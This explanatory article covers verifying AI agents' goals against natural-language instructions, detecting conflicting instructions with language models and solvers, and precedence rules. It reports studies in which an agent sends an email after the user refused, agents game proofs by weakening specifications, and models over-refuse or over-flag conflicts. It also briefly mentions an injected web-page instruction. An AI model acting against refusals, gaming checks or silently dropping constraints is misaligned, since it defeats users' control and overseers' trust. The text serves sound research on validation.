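# Checking that an AI agent's current goal matches its intended goal when the goal is written in natural language

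## What is compared with what: the intended goal, the written instructions and the goal the agent acts on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as answering. The model picks an action, a software tool such as a mail client or a command line carries it out, and the model reads the result. This repeats until the model stops. People tell agents what to do in ordinary language. The company that deploys the agent writes a system prompt, which the model receives before any conversation starts. Other instructions come from the user's messages and from files of standing rules that the agent loads as it works. No compiler gives this text a fixed meaning. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, describe an agent's "program" as spread over prompts, tools, memories and execution traces, parts of which the agent may rewrite while it runs.

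Checking whether an agent is doing what its user wanted involves several questions. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that follows instructions from one that follows the intention behind them. It uses King Midas as a warning, because his wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted as he stated it, not as he meant it. Analytics India Magazine reports that researchers at DeepMind made a similar distinction between a person's wishes, the blueprint that engineers build from, and the behaviour of the finished system.

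The *intended goal* is what the person instructing the agent wants done, including limits they did not write down. The *instruction set* is the natural-language text that states the goal and its limits. A *formalization*, which many systems don't use, translates an instruction into a logical formula that a program can reason about. The *current goal* is the goal the agent is acting on at a given moment, as far as its working text or behaviour shows it. A *validator* is any program or model that checks whether a text, formula or action agrees with the instruction set, and a *judge* is a language model used as a validator.

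### An email agent with three rules

Suppose the owner of a mailbox tells an email agent to (1) archive every message older than 30 days, (2) never move a client's message without approval, and (3) finish without asking anything. A person in a hurry could easily write all three. Rule 2 is a *side constraint*, an instruction that limits how the agent may do the task and applies for as long as the task continues. A solver can prove that the three rules conflict if the mailbox holds a client message older than 30 days that nobody has approved moving.

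The intended goal here might be a tidy inbox in which no live contract goes missing. The instruction set is the three sentences. A formalization would be a formula about messages, their ages, their senders and the agent's moves. The current goal is whatever the agent is pursuing when it reaches message 212, which by then could be "get the inbox to zero".

### Where the links break

Written instructions can fall short of the intended goal because people leave things out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such omissions in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and ran each with its restrictions written out and with them left unstated, for 2,880 runs per version. With the restrictions stated, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and complied with the restrictions in 98.7%. Without them, agents completed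 the task in 77.5% of runs but complied in only 4.7%, and no run achieved both. The completion rate alone would not have revealed the problem. Graders applied the restrictions even when the request omitted them, so the 4.7% reflects the omission rather than carelessness by the agents.

A sensible assistant would infer some unwritten limits. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of "Delete old documents to free up space", which does not cover active projects or files without a backup. The best of the 16 models tested met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That figure is too low for everyday requests, because the paper includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. Newer models have also come out since.

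The gap between the instruction set and a formalization of it comes from translation. Barke and Murali give a small example in which a formal rule lets an agent read a message and then reply to the sender, unless the address is a no-reply one. The rule's vocabulary covers only reading and sending email. An agent that reads the message, leaks a password and then replies still satisfies the rule, because the rule has no symbol for leaking and so cannot forbid it.

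A formula also needs a record of behaviour to apply to, and a gap can arise from how that behaviour is recorded. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, the rule is that no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a file and hands the work to a sub-agent. One faithful log of the run places the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, which satisfies the rule. Another faithful log of the same run places the release after the sub-agent finishes, which violates it.

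The last gap, between the instruction set and the current goal, arises in execution. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested skills, which are add-on packages of instructions that agents load for particular jobs. One skill for office email told the agent to show a plan and ask for a "yes" before sending anything. The agent showed the plan, the user refused, and the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had implicitly confirmed by supplying the details earlier. The agent had the full rule in view; losing sight of a rule during a long task is a separate failure. Li and colleagues found at least one such violation in 120 of 402 skills. In 46 of those 120, a judge that read only the text had rated every safety rule as well written.

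The mailbox owner cares about the remaining pair, the intended goal and the current goal. Whether the links between them agree is imperfect evidence of whether these two goals match. For example, an agent that stops to ask about a contract thread has broken rule 3 but may have done exactly what the owner would have wanted.

### Why no validator can read the intention

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise version of the argument, for users who ask a model to write programs in a language they cannot read. Let U be the set of programs the user would accept, since there are usually many acceptable ways to do a job. No one can test by computation whether a program belongs to U, because only the user knows what U contains and the user cannot read the programs. There may not even be an algorithm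 that decides membership in every case.

The user then writes a description, and someone or something translates it into a formal specification. Call S the set of programs that satisfy the specification. We can test whether a program is in S. If the description is good, S contains all of U, but it usually contains other programs too, because the description leaves details open. For example, a request to "create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify the file's owner or contents. A program can therefore pass the test for S and still be outside U. Councilman and colleagues propose listing the choices a program makes that the specification left open and asking the user to confirm them. They regard the need for this confirmation as inherent in the problem, not a design choice. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Intent Formalization*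 (Lahiri, 2026) reach the same conclusion from their own definitions.

The argument also applies to agents if we replace programs with courses of action. A validator receives texts, formulas and logs, and can compare any of them with any other. If the mailbox owner adds a fourth sentence, answers a question or approves a sample of moves, the validator has more to compare, which can help a great deal. But each addition is another expression of the intention and has its own gaps.

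A capable model can often work out what people mean. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind those, and "background desiderata", which are standards the user might not mention even if asked. A model that does this well produces a good guess at U, but it is still a guess until the person confirms it, even if several models make the same one. Councilman and colleagues asked six models to write a program from the description "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", meaning a copy within the remote machine. All six wrote code that copied the file from the controlling machine to the remote one, so a vote among them would have unanimously favoured the wrong interpretation.

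Inferring a person's goal from their behaviour instead of their words raises a different problem. Gabriel, drawing on earlier work on this kind of inference, points out that any given behaviour would be the best choice under many different goals.

The person can still be wrong. Gabriel notes that intentions can be irrational or rest on bad information. People also misread formal versions of their own wishes. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the shared elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an empty list satisfies it for any inputs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications in the proof language Lean, lists 21 problems whose specification misinterprets the task outright, and warns that human review can miss subtle errors too. The person's authority means only that if they say "that is not what I meant" and the validator reports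 a match, no further document could settle the matter in the validator's favour.

### The logical terms

Let O stand for "the message is older than 30 days" and A for "the agent archives the message". Rule 1, applied to one message, becomes O → A (if O, then A). A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if some situation makes all of them true. The pair O → A and ¬A ("the agent does not archive the message") is satisfiable, since a five-day-old message left in the inbox fits both. Adding O makes the set *unsatisfiable*, because no situation fits all three. A *solver* is a program that determines whether a set is satisfiable and, if it is, gives an example. The example is called a *witness* when it is a concrete situation in which two formulas differ in truth value or a rule fails.

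One formula *entails* another if every situation that makes the first true also makes the second true. For example, "the agent moves no messages" entails "the agent moves no client's message without approval". The second does not entail the first, because an agent that moves only a newsletter satisfies the second but not the first. Solvers test whether P entails Q by checking whether P together with ¬Q is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes both true.

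In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) use entailment to split the correctness of a formalization into two conditions. A formula is *sufficient* if it permits only what the person intends, which makes it safe to enforce. It is *necessary* if it permits everything the person intends, which makes it safe to rely on as an assumption. If F is the set of behaviours the formula permits and I is the set the person intends, the formula is sufficient when F ⊆ I and necessary when I ⊆ F.

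Consider rule 2 alone, and suppose the owner means exactly what it says. "Move no messages" is sufficient but not necessary, because it also blocks harmless moves. "Delete no client's message without approval" is necessary, if deleting counts as moving, but not sufficient, because it lets the agent archive a client's message without approval. Showing that a formula has only one of these properties is worth little, because a formula that forbids everything is sufficient for any goal, and one that forbids nothing is necessary for any goal.

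Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite ways. Dai and colleagues call a formula sound if it is sufficient and complete if it is necessary. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the faulty ones. High soundness in one paper can therefore correspond to high completeness in another.

### The error rates

Validators that do not rely on proofs make mistakes. The usual statistics count a flagged fault as a positive. Suppose a validator examines 100 planned actions, 10 of which break the instructions. It flags 12 actions, of which 8 break the instructions and 4 do not.

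| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | Share of real faults missed | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound cases wrongly flagged | 4 of 90, or 4.4% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are real faults | 8 of 12, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of real faults flagged | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 73% |

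Precision and F1 both depend on how common faults are. If both error rates stay the same but only one action in a thousand is faulty, then among 100,000 actions the validator catches 80 of the 100 faults and raises 4,440 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are real. Precision measured on a test set in which half the cases are faulty is therefore a very poor guide to the precision the mailbox owner would see in a working week.

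Formal methods can also produce errors. Councilman and colleagues' system, Astrogator, verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. If reporting a fault counts as the positive outcome, its false-positive rate is 17% and its false-negative rate is 8%. Some authors, including Acar and Goldweber, count acceptance as the positive outcome instead, so their false positives are faults that the check misses.

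### Verifying a goal and lowering the rate of error

The phrase "verify the agent's goal" combines two questions that engineers separate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines verification as giving grounds for believing that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?") and validation as ensuring that the specification and the system meet people's needs ("did I build the right system?"). A solver can help a great deal with verification, but validation requires checking with the person.

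To verify the mailbox owner's goal, a validator would have to show that the formal rules are sufficient for what the owner intends, and the evidence for that must ultimately rest on the owner's confirmation. The validator would have to cover every mailbox and every course of action that can occur, whereas a test suite covers finitely many. The model of the world used in the proof would have to represent everything that matters, including passwords. The agent would also have to act on the rules that the validator checked, not on a later rewording of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out similar requirements as three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that issues a proof others can audit.

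If one of these is missing, the proof may still be correct but prove something else. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a software library labelled "verified" although the theorem covers only one sequence of calls. The risk grows when the agent writes the specification itself. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the agent can restrict the inputs to an easy case or add a rule that asserts the desired result, and the proof checker will accept either.

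A validator that falls short of this can still be well worth running, but showing that it makes errors rarer requires measuring both of its error rates on cases like those the agent will meet. Even then, the answer key is a stand-in for the intention. AM-Bench used a full specification that the researchers had prepared for each task, so its scores measure agreement with a written account of what somebody wants.

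Acar and Goldweber's method combines a proof with a measured error rate. They give a machine-checked proof that their procedure selects only sufficient formulas for enforcement, provided that a language model answering small entailment questions never accepts a false entailment. Whether the model meets that condition has to be tested by experiment. In 20 expert-adjudicated cases on security properties of Amazon's cloud services, every selection was safe, but at the usual 95% level this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. On 152 further statements, they had a judge flag suspicious selections and inspected those by hand. They found three that were too weak to guarantee what the statement meant, and there may be more because nobody inspected the unflagged selections.

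## Finding contradictory instructions with language models

A *conflict* is a set of instructions that cannot all be followed in some situation that can occur. People seldom write "do this" and "don't do this" next to each other, so a conflict often appears only in particular situations. For example, the agent can follow all three of the mailbox owner's rules until it reaches an old client message that nobody has approved moving.

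Conflicts accumulate when several people edit the same instructions, or when one person keeps several versions. Programmers often leave standing rules for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which different products read. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections from such files and found that 62 (16.1%) gave different guidance. Some of those differences may be deliberate, and differing files create a conflict only for an agent that loads both.

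There are three main ways to use language models to look for contradictory instructions. One can ask a model whether the whole text contradicts itself, have a model compare parts of the text with each other, or give several models the same instructions and see where their behaviour differs.

### Asking a model about the whole text

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test of the simplest approach. They wrote 100 short requests by hand, such as asking for an email to a software developer, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o add six types of requirement to each: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then added requirements that contradicted the existing ones. For example, an email that had to contain exactly five sentences now also had to contain at least ten. Some contradictions, like this one, were within a single type, while others were between types, such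 as a required phrase that clashes with the required style.

Adding one contradiction at a time produced 864 instructions, each with a single conflict. He et al. sorted these into nine sets, one for each kind of conflict, and added the same 100 conflict-free instructions to every set, so exactly half the cases in most sets were conflict-free. The models had to answer yes or no.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best average F1 score, 91.5%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet came second with 87.3%. Random guessing would score about 49%, and several small open models did worse. Most models scored lower on conflicts between types than on conflicts within a type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 92.7% within a type and 74.6% between types. The gap was much smaller for the newest models in the test, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet (87.7% and 86.3%), so this weakness may be disappearing.

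An F1 score does not show which kind of error a model makes. But because all nine sets contain the same 100 conflict-free instructions, we can work back from the nine published scores to the numbers of errors that would produce them:

| Model | Average F1 | Conflicts missed | Conflict-free instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 70 of 864 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 12 of 864 | 26 of 100 |

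Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed almost no conflicts, but it raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the sound instructions. Suppose a company checks 1,000 instruction sets and one in 20 contains a conflict. At these error rates, Claude 4.5 Sonnet would find 49 of the 50 conflicts and raise 247 false alarms, so about one in six of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-R1 would find 46 conflicts and raise 76 false alarms.

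Contradictions are probably harder to find in real instructions than in ConInstruct, where two annotators revised any conflict that seemed unclear. For instance, they would have rewritten "The email must be brief" because it does not definitely contradict a requirement of 150 to 200 words. Instructions for agents contain plenty of cases like this, and nobody revises them first. The test instructions were also short, at about 139 words before the contradiction, which always came at the end.

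### Noticing a conflict without being asked

An agent is usually given instructions and a task without being asked whether the instructions conflict. He et al. therefore gave six models conflicting instructions as ordinary requests and classified 3,600 responses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it mentioned the conflict, chose a resolution itself and carried on. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o produced an answer 97.5% of the time without indicating that it had ignored a requirement.

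He and colleagues prompted four models to look for conflicts and ask about any they found. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions with one conflict, up from 1% without this prompt. But it also asked about a nonexistent conflict in 40% of the conflict-free instructions. This false-positive rate ranged from 22% to 53% across the four models, which is high enough to drive users away from an email agent.

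*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) ran a similar test with video on ten later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model received 100 videos with instructions that no response could satisfy. One instruction about a cooking video required the response to mention the visible ingredients, but also required every substantive noun phrase to refer to a person or a utensil. Nothing in the prompt hinted at a problem. Only 60 of the 1,000 responses pointed out a conflict, and 65 of the 100 instructions had conflicts that no model pointed out.

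These results are not directly comparable with ConInstruct's because the conflicts are subtler, the models also have to understand a video, and most of the ten models are small and open. In 23 of the 25 cases where a response clearly favoured either a positive requirement or a prohibition, it followed the positive requirement. That is worrying for people who instruct agents, because side constraints are often prohibitions, such as "don't delete", "don't send" or "don't move a client's message".

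### Comparing the text block by block

Contradictory rules are harder to spot in a long system prompt. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, examined the prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The Claude Code prompt was by far the longest at 1,490 lines. Mason split it into 56 blocks and labelled each one by its topics and by whether it required something, prohibited something, gave advice or supplied information.

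Five rules then define what counts as a problem between two blocks. For example, two blocks conflict if one requires an action that the other prohibits, and they are duplicates if their wording is identical. Ordinary code can apply the simplest rules, but the others need a language model that reads one pair of blocks at a time.

Mason's analysis of the Claude Code prompt identified 21 patterns of interference. Four were direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to keep a to-do list. The general instructions were to "ALWAYS" use it, but the instructions for saving a set of code changes and for proposing them to colleagues were to "NEVER" use it. Another 13 patterns were rules that appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording. The copies agreed, but editing one without the others could create a conflict. The last four were unclear priorities and unstated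 dependencies between sections.

Someone could reasonably read the TodoWrite prohibitions as exceptions to the general rule, much as lawyers let a specific provision override a general one. If Anthropic's engineers meant this, they could have removed the contradiction by adding "except when saving changes". The check is still useful because it shows where readers have to infer the exception.

Mason judged that a program could have found 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model, by comparing topics and force. However, Mason had labelled the blocks by hand, so much of the work of understanding the prompt was done before any program would start. The remaining pattern involved a planning mode that restricts the file-editing tools and a rule elsewhere that forbids using the command line for file operations. Together they leave the agent no permitted way to edit a file, and seeing this requires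 understanding how the two sections interact.

In a separate exercise, Mason had a series of language models read the three prompts and note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings for a total of $0.27. After an external review, Mason corrected the paper in October 2026 and withdrew several claims about this exercise:

- The original version claimed that human review and agreement between models protected against invented findings. Mason had recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and each model had instructions not to repeat what earlier models had found, so the models could not confirm one another.
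- The paper had described a rule of stopping only when three models in a row saw no point in continuing. Mason had followed it for Claude Code, but had stopped after a single such vote for the other two prompts.
- The claim that different models discover different classes of problem became a hypothesis. Telling each model to avoid earlier findings would produce the same pattern even if all the models were identical.

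Nobody knows how many of the 152 findings are real. The 21 patterns have no error rate either, because Mason's hand-made list was both the answer key and the reported result. *Arbiter* is good evidence that a widely used prompt contained contradictions, since anyone can compare the TodoWrite passages, but it doesn't measure how reliably the method would find contradictions in another prompt.

### The arithmetic of pairs

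Comparing every pair of blocks can produce many false alarms, even when the judge is usually right. A text with n blocks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 56 blocks make 1,540 pairs. Suppose four of those pairs are real contradictions, and the judge catches all four but also wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. It would then raise about 77 false alarms, and only about 5% of its flags would be real. The false-positive rate would have to be at most about 0.26% for false alarms not to outnumber real contradictions.

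The 5% is a fairly modest assumption. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) measured how often language models wrongly faulted valid software requirements. The median false-positive rate was zero when the models checked whether a requirement was correct or appropriate, 9% when they checked whether it was complete, and 18% when they checked whether it expressed only one requirement. Those tests concerned single requirements, so rates for pairs could be higher or lower.

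One remedy is to compare only pairs that might conflict. Mason's method skips pairs that share no topic and pairs whose force rules out the problem in question, which leaves 100 to 200 pairs. With the same 5% error rate, the judge would raise 5 to 10 false alarms alongside the four real contradictions. A person could check those in a few minutes.

But a filter can also discard real conflicts. *Policy Central* (2026) tested this on policy documents that police departments use. Models were fairly good at judging whether two given passages conflicted, but finding the conflicting pairs was harder. One system, which screened pairs and then checked the suspicious ones, caught 61.5% of the conflicts, even though its designers had tuned it to flag too much rather than too little. Another, which retrieved similar passages and then judged them, caught between 41.8% and 46.2%. Retrieval can miss conflicts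 because it ranks passages by overall similarity, while two contradictory rules may differ in one detail, with one of them buried in a passage about other things.

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before AI agents existed. *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a requirements document can contain tens of thousands of requirements, very few of which conflict. Ten thousand requirements form about 50 million pairs, so a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 2.5 million false alarms. Deciding whether two requirements conflict can also require a judge to make assumptions. For example, the paper counts "compiled from source code using a Java compiler" as conflicting with "executed by a Python interpreter", which is right only if both requirements describe the same program.

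Checking each edit as it happens produces far fewer false alarms than checking every pair of blocks in the prompt. If the owner of a 56-block prompt changes one block, only 55 pairs need rechecking, and a 5% error rate yields about three false alarms.

A pairwise check cannot find conflicts that appear only among three or more rules, however good the judge is. In the mailbox owner's case, the agent can follow any two of the rules by asking for approval, leaving the client's message where it is, or archiving it without asking, depending on the pair, but it can't follow all of them. Thirty of the 100 instructions in *VCIFBench* have the same structure. Solvers are better suited to these cases.

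### Watching several models follow the same specification

One can look for situations in which models that are supposed to follow the same instructions behave differently, instead of reading the instructions for faults. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. A developer writes a model specification to set out how its models should behave, and uses it in training them. Models trained on the same specification should respond similarly when it gives clear directions for a situation, but may respond differently when its principles conflict.

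The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote user requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, and versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% of IT costs, with no caveats. Filtering left more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000.

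Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed every model's answer on that scale. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever of the two values gave the larger result. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, the standard deviation when six models score 2 and six score 5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

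Zhang, Sleight and their co-authors tested whether disagreement between models is linked to faults in a specification, using five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the specification and decided by majority vote whether each response complied. All five OpenAI models failed to comply in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. When the researchers sorted a further sample by degree of disagreement, the share rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

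Some of these failures came from contradictory principles. The specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. For some requests that might have come from a legitimate researcher, the judges faulted answers as unsafe and refusals for assuming bad intentions. In other cases the principle was vague. Two models gave different views on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and the judges faulted both for lacking an "objective point of view", although it is hard to say what an objective view of that question would be.

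Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which passages to reread, but it does not prove that a passage is faulty. Principles truly conflict in a situation only if no response could satisfy all of them. In about 90% of even the most divisive scenarios, at least one of the five responses passed the vote, so if the judges were right about that response, the specification could be followed. The models may also have disagreed because the specification allowed different responses. For example, when users asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined and only some suggested safer alternatives, but the judges accepted every response.

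Models can differ for reasons unrelated to the specification. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan because Anthropic had fitted it with a separate filter for biological risks. Some larger models refused to write Rust code with "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the language, while smaller models wrote it. The format of the questions can also affect the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the choices they made in specific dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings of values rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When models could also give those answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. A scenario written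 to force a choice may therefore suggest a preference that the model barely has.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that a specification is sound either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should have presented perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement between models would have missed this case.

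Disagreement among the judges added further uncertainty. Any two of them agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses, and their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of responses and o3 to 36%. If one judge's objection were enough to count as a failure, the share of highly divisive scenarios in which all five models failed would be 49.4% instead of 9.7%. The paper attributes most of these differences to how the judges interpreted the specification rather than to carelessness. The number of faults found in a specification therefore depends heavily on whose interpretation is used.

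### Whether an agent can audit its own instructions

Mason argues in *Arbiter* that the agent that resolves a conflict between instructions cannot also detect it, because the judgment a model uses to smooth over contradictory instructions also keeps it from recognizing the contradiction. If so, any check would have to come from outside the agent.

*Arbiter* does not test this, because Mason analysed the text of the prompts and never ran the agents. It does contain some evidence against a strong version of the claim, since a Claude model evidently did look for contradictions in Claude's instructions. The first model to read the Claude Code prompt was Claude Opus 4.6, made by the same company as Claude Code. It produced 21 findings, and Mason lists structural contradictions among its main focuses.

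*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving five small and mid-sized models a system prompt with two opposed personas of equal authority, such as a risk-seeking adviser and a risk-averse one. Under the same prompt, each model had to complete ordinary tasks, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, and answer a direct question about whether the two personas were compatible. When asked directly, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. During the tasks, 50% of responses did not mention it, and only 7% stated that the personas were incompatible.

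So these models could recognize the conflict in their own instructions but often did not mention it while working. The 96% probably overstates their ability to detect conflicts, since every pair of personas was opposed. A model that always answered "there is some tension" would have scored just as well, and ConInstruct suggests that models do over-report conflicts when asked.

When a model doesn't mention the conflict, a user has little reason to suspect that its answer favours one persona. In 45% of the responses to the combined personas, the model followed one and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those still leaned to one side. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the apparent compromises favoured the buyer.

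Agents can also report a conflict unprompted. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave coding agents an instruction file that no longer matched the conventions in the existing code. Claude Code mentioned the mismatch in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs. A conflict between instructions and existing code may be easier to spot than one between two instructions.

In the 79 runs where Claude Code reported the conflict, 86.2% of its choices still followed the outdated file. One reply listed existing files that broke the rules in CLAUDE.md, as if the code were at fault. Claude Code also reported the conflict in its final reply, after the work was done. Such a late report is a bigger problem when an agent sends emails than when it writes code, because a programmer can still revise the code.

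The evidence shows only that a model busy with a task doesn't reliably report conflicts in its instructions, whether or not it could recognize them. Mason's claim goes further than that. The practical remedy is to have the same model check the instructions for conflicts as a separate task before work begins, and have someone review what it flags. An independent model may catch conflicts that the agent's own model misses, but nobody has yet shown how much that adds.

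### What precedence rules settle

An agent can resolve some conflicts without asking the user, because a rule already determines which instruction takes priority. Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank text that arrives through tools. OpenAI's Model Spec has five such levels. If a web page contains an instruction to forward every message to a stranger, the mailbox agent should ignore it and follow the owner's conflicting instructions.

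Ranking instructions by source cannot settle a conflict between instructions from the same source, such as the two TodoWrite rules in the Claude Code system prompt or the owner's three mailbox rules. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave each instruction a numbered rank and told the model to follow as many instructions as possible. When two conflicted, the model was supposed to follow the one with the lower number, or the later one if the numbers were equal.

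The models struggled when tasks had up to 12 ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 42.7% of 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. The scoring was strict, because a model failed a task if it broke any winning instruction, and a typical coding task had six of those plus unit tests. Still, OpenAI had reported scores above 99% for GPT-5 on simpler tests with two ranks. When the researchers added ranks and conflicts but kept the number of winning instructions fixed, accuracy dropped by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

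GPT-5.4's pass rate on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with a high reasoning setting. But an agent can apply a precedence rule inconsistently even when the rule is clear, and results changed with variations that should have made no difference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did about eight points worse when the ranks were expressed as scores, with the higher score winning. For five of the six models tested, changing the scores slightly while keeping their order switched the result between pass and fail on at least 8% of tasks.

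Training can make models follow the higher-ranked instruction more often when instructions conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trained two small models on cases in which whole goals conflicted, and the rate at which they did this rose by 34.3 and 19.4 percentage points. Their performance on tasks without conflicts barely changed.

Even an agent that applied precedence perfectly would need someone to assign the right ranks. Zhang, Li and their co-authors assume that the developer supplies the ranks, and draw them at random for their test. Ranks based on an instruction's source also don't reflect whether the instruction is still current, so an outdated instruction file may keep its rank long after the team has changed its habits.

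Tie-breaking rules can also cause problems. He et al. found that when two requirements conflict, models are more likely to satisfy the later one, even when not told to. Suppose the mailbox agent always follows the later rule. The owner's rules end with the approval rule and then the rule against asking questions, so those two prevail, and the agent leaves the old client message in the inbox. If the owner had happened to write the archiving rule last and the approval rule first, the agent would archive the message without approval. The owner would have meant the same thing in both cases, but in the second they could lose track of a live contract.

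## Translating instructions into logic and testing them with a solver

A solver checks all the rules together, so it can find the conflict among the mailbox owner's three rules that a pairwise comparison misses. Solvers work on formulas, so the instructions have to be translated first, and language models now do much of this translation. The procedure has four steps: choosing a fixed vocabulary, translating each rule into it, adding the unstated background facts that the rules depend on, and querying the solver.

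### The mailbox rules as formulas

The vocabulary is a list of variables and their types, such as true-or-false or number. For a single message, five true-or-false variables are enough: *old* (the message is more than 30 days old), *client* (a client sent it), *move* (the agent moves it, which includes archiving it), *approved* (the owner has approved the move) and *asked* (the agent has asked the owner). All the formulas have to share this vocabulary. If one formula used *archive* and another used *move*, with nothing linking the two variables, the solver would treat them as unrelated and miss conflicts between the formulas.

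A vocabulary can also introduce an error. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band download her new album. If the vocabulary records only that a person has the role "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check can reveal the mistake. The system therefore has a reviewer approve each term before anyone uses it.

With ∧ for "and", the owner's three rules become:

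1. old → move
2. (move ∧ client) → approved
3. ¬asked

The owner also takes for granted that approval comes only in answer to a question, so we add the background fact approved → asked.

Now suppose the agent reaches an old message from a client, so *old* and *client* are both true. Rule 1 makes *move* true. Rule 2 then makes *approved* true, and the background fact makes *asked* true, but rule 3 makes *asked* false. No assignment of values fits, and the solver reports that the set is unsatisfiable. Many solvers also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the formulas that is already contradictory, which tells the owner where to look. Here the core contains all six formulas: the two facts about the message, the three rules and the background fact. Dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. If we drop one rule at a time, the solver finds these values for the same old client message:

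| Rules kept | move | approved | asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | true | true | true |
| 1 and 3 | true | false | false |
| 2 and 3 | false | false | false |

The background fact, approved → asked, matters as much as the rules. It is false if the owner has approved some moves in advance, and the agent can then follow all three rules for those messages. The solver cannot check whether the fact is true of this owner.

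### The situations assumed possible

The contradiction arises only when there is an old client message. If we remove the facts *old* and *client*, the solver finds the remaining four formulas satisfiable and might return the example of a five-day-old newsletter that the agent leaves alone. This shows that the agent can follow the rules in at least one situation, but the owner wants to know whether it can follow them in every situation that can occur.

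We can ask that by having the solver look for values of *old* and *client* for which no values of the other three variables satisfy the rules. It will return the old client message. Testing *old* and *client* separately would not find the problem, because the agent can archive an old newsletter and can leave a recent client message where it is.

Twenty true-or-false facts have more than a million combinations, many of which cannot occur. Someone has to write background facts that exclude the impossible combinations, or the solver will report conflicts that never arise. But background facts that exclude too much hide real conflicts. For example, if the owner wrongly states that no client message stays in the inbox for 30 days, the solver will find nothing wrong with the three rules.

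### Four audits of a rule set

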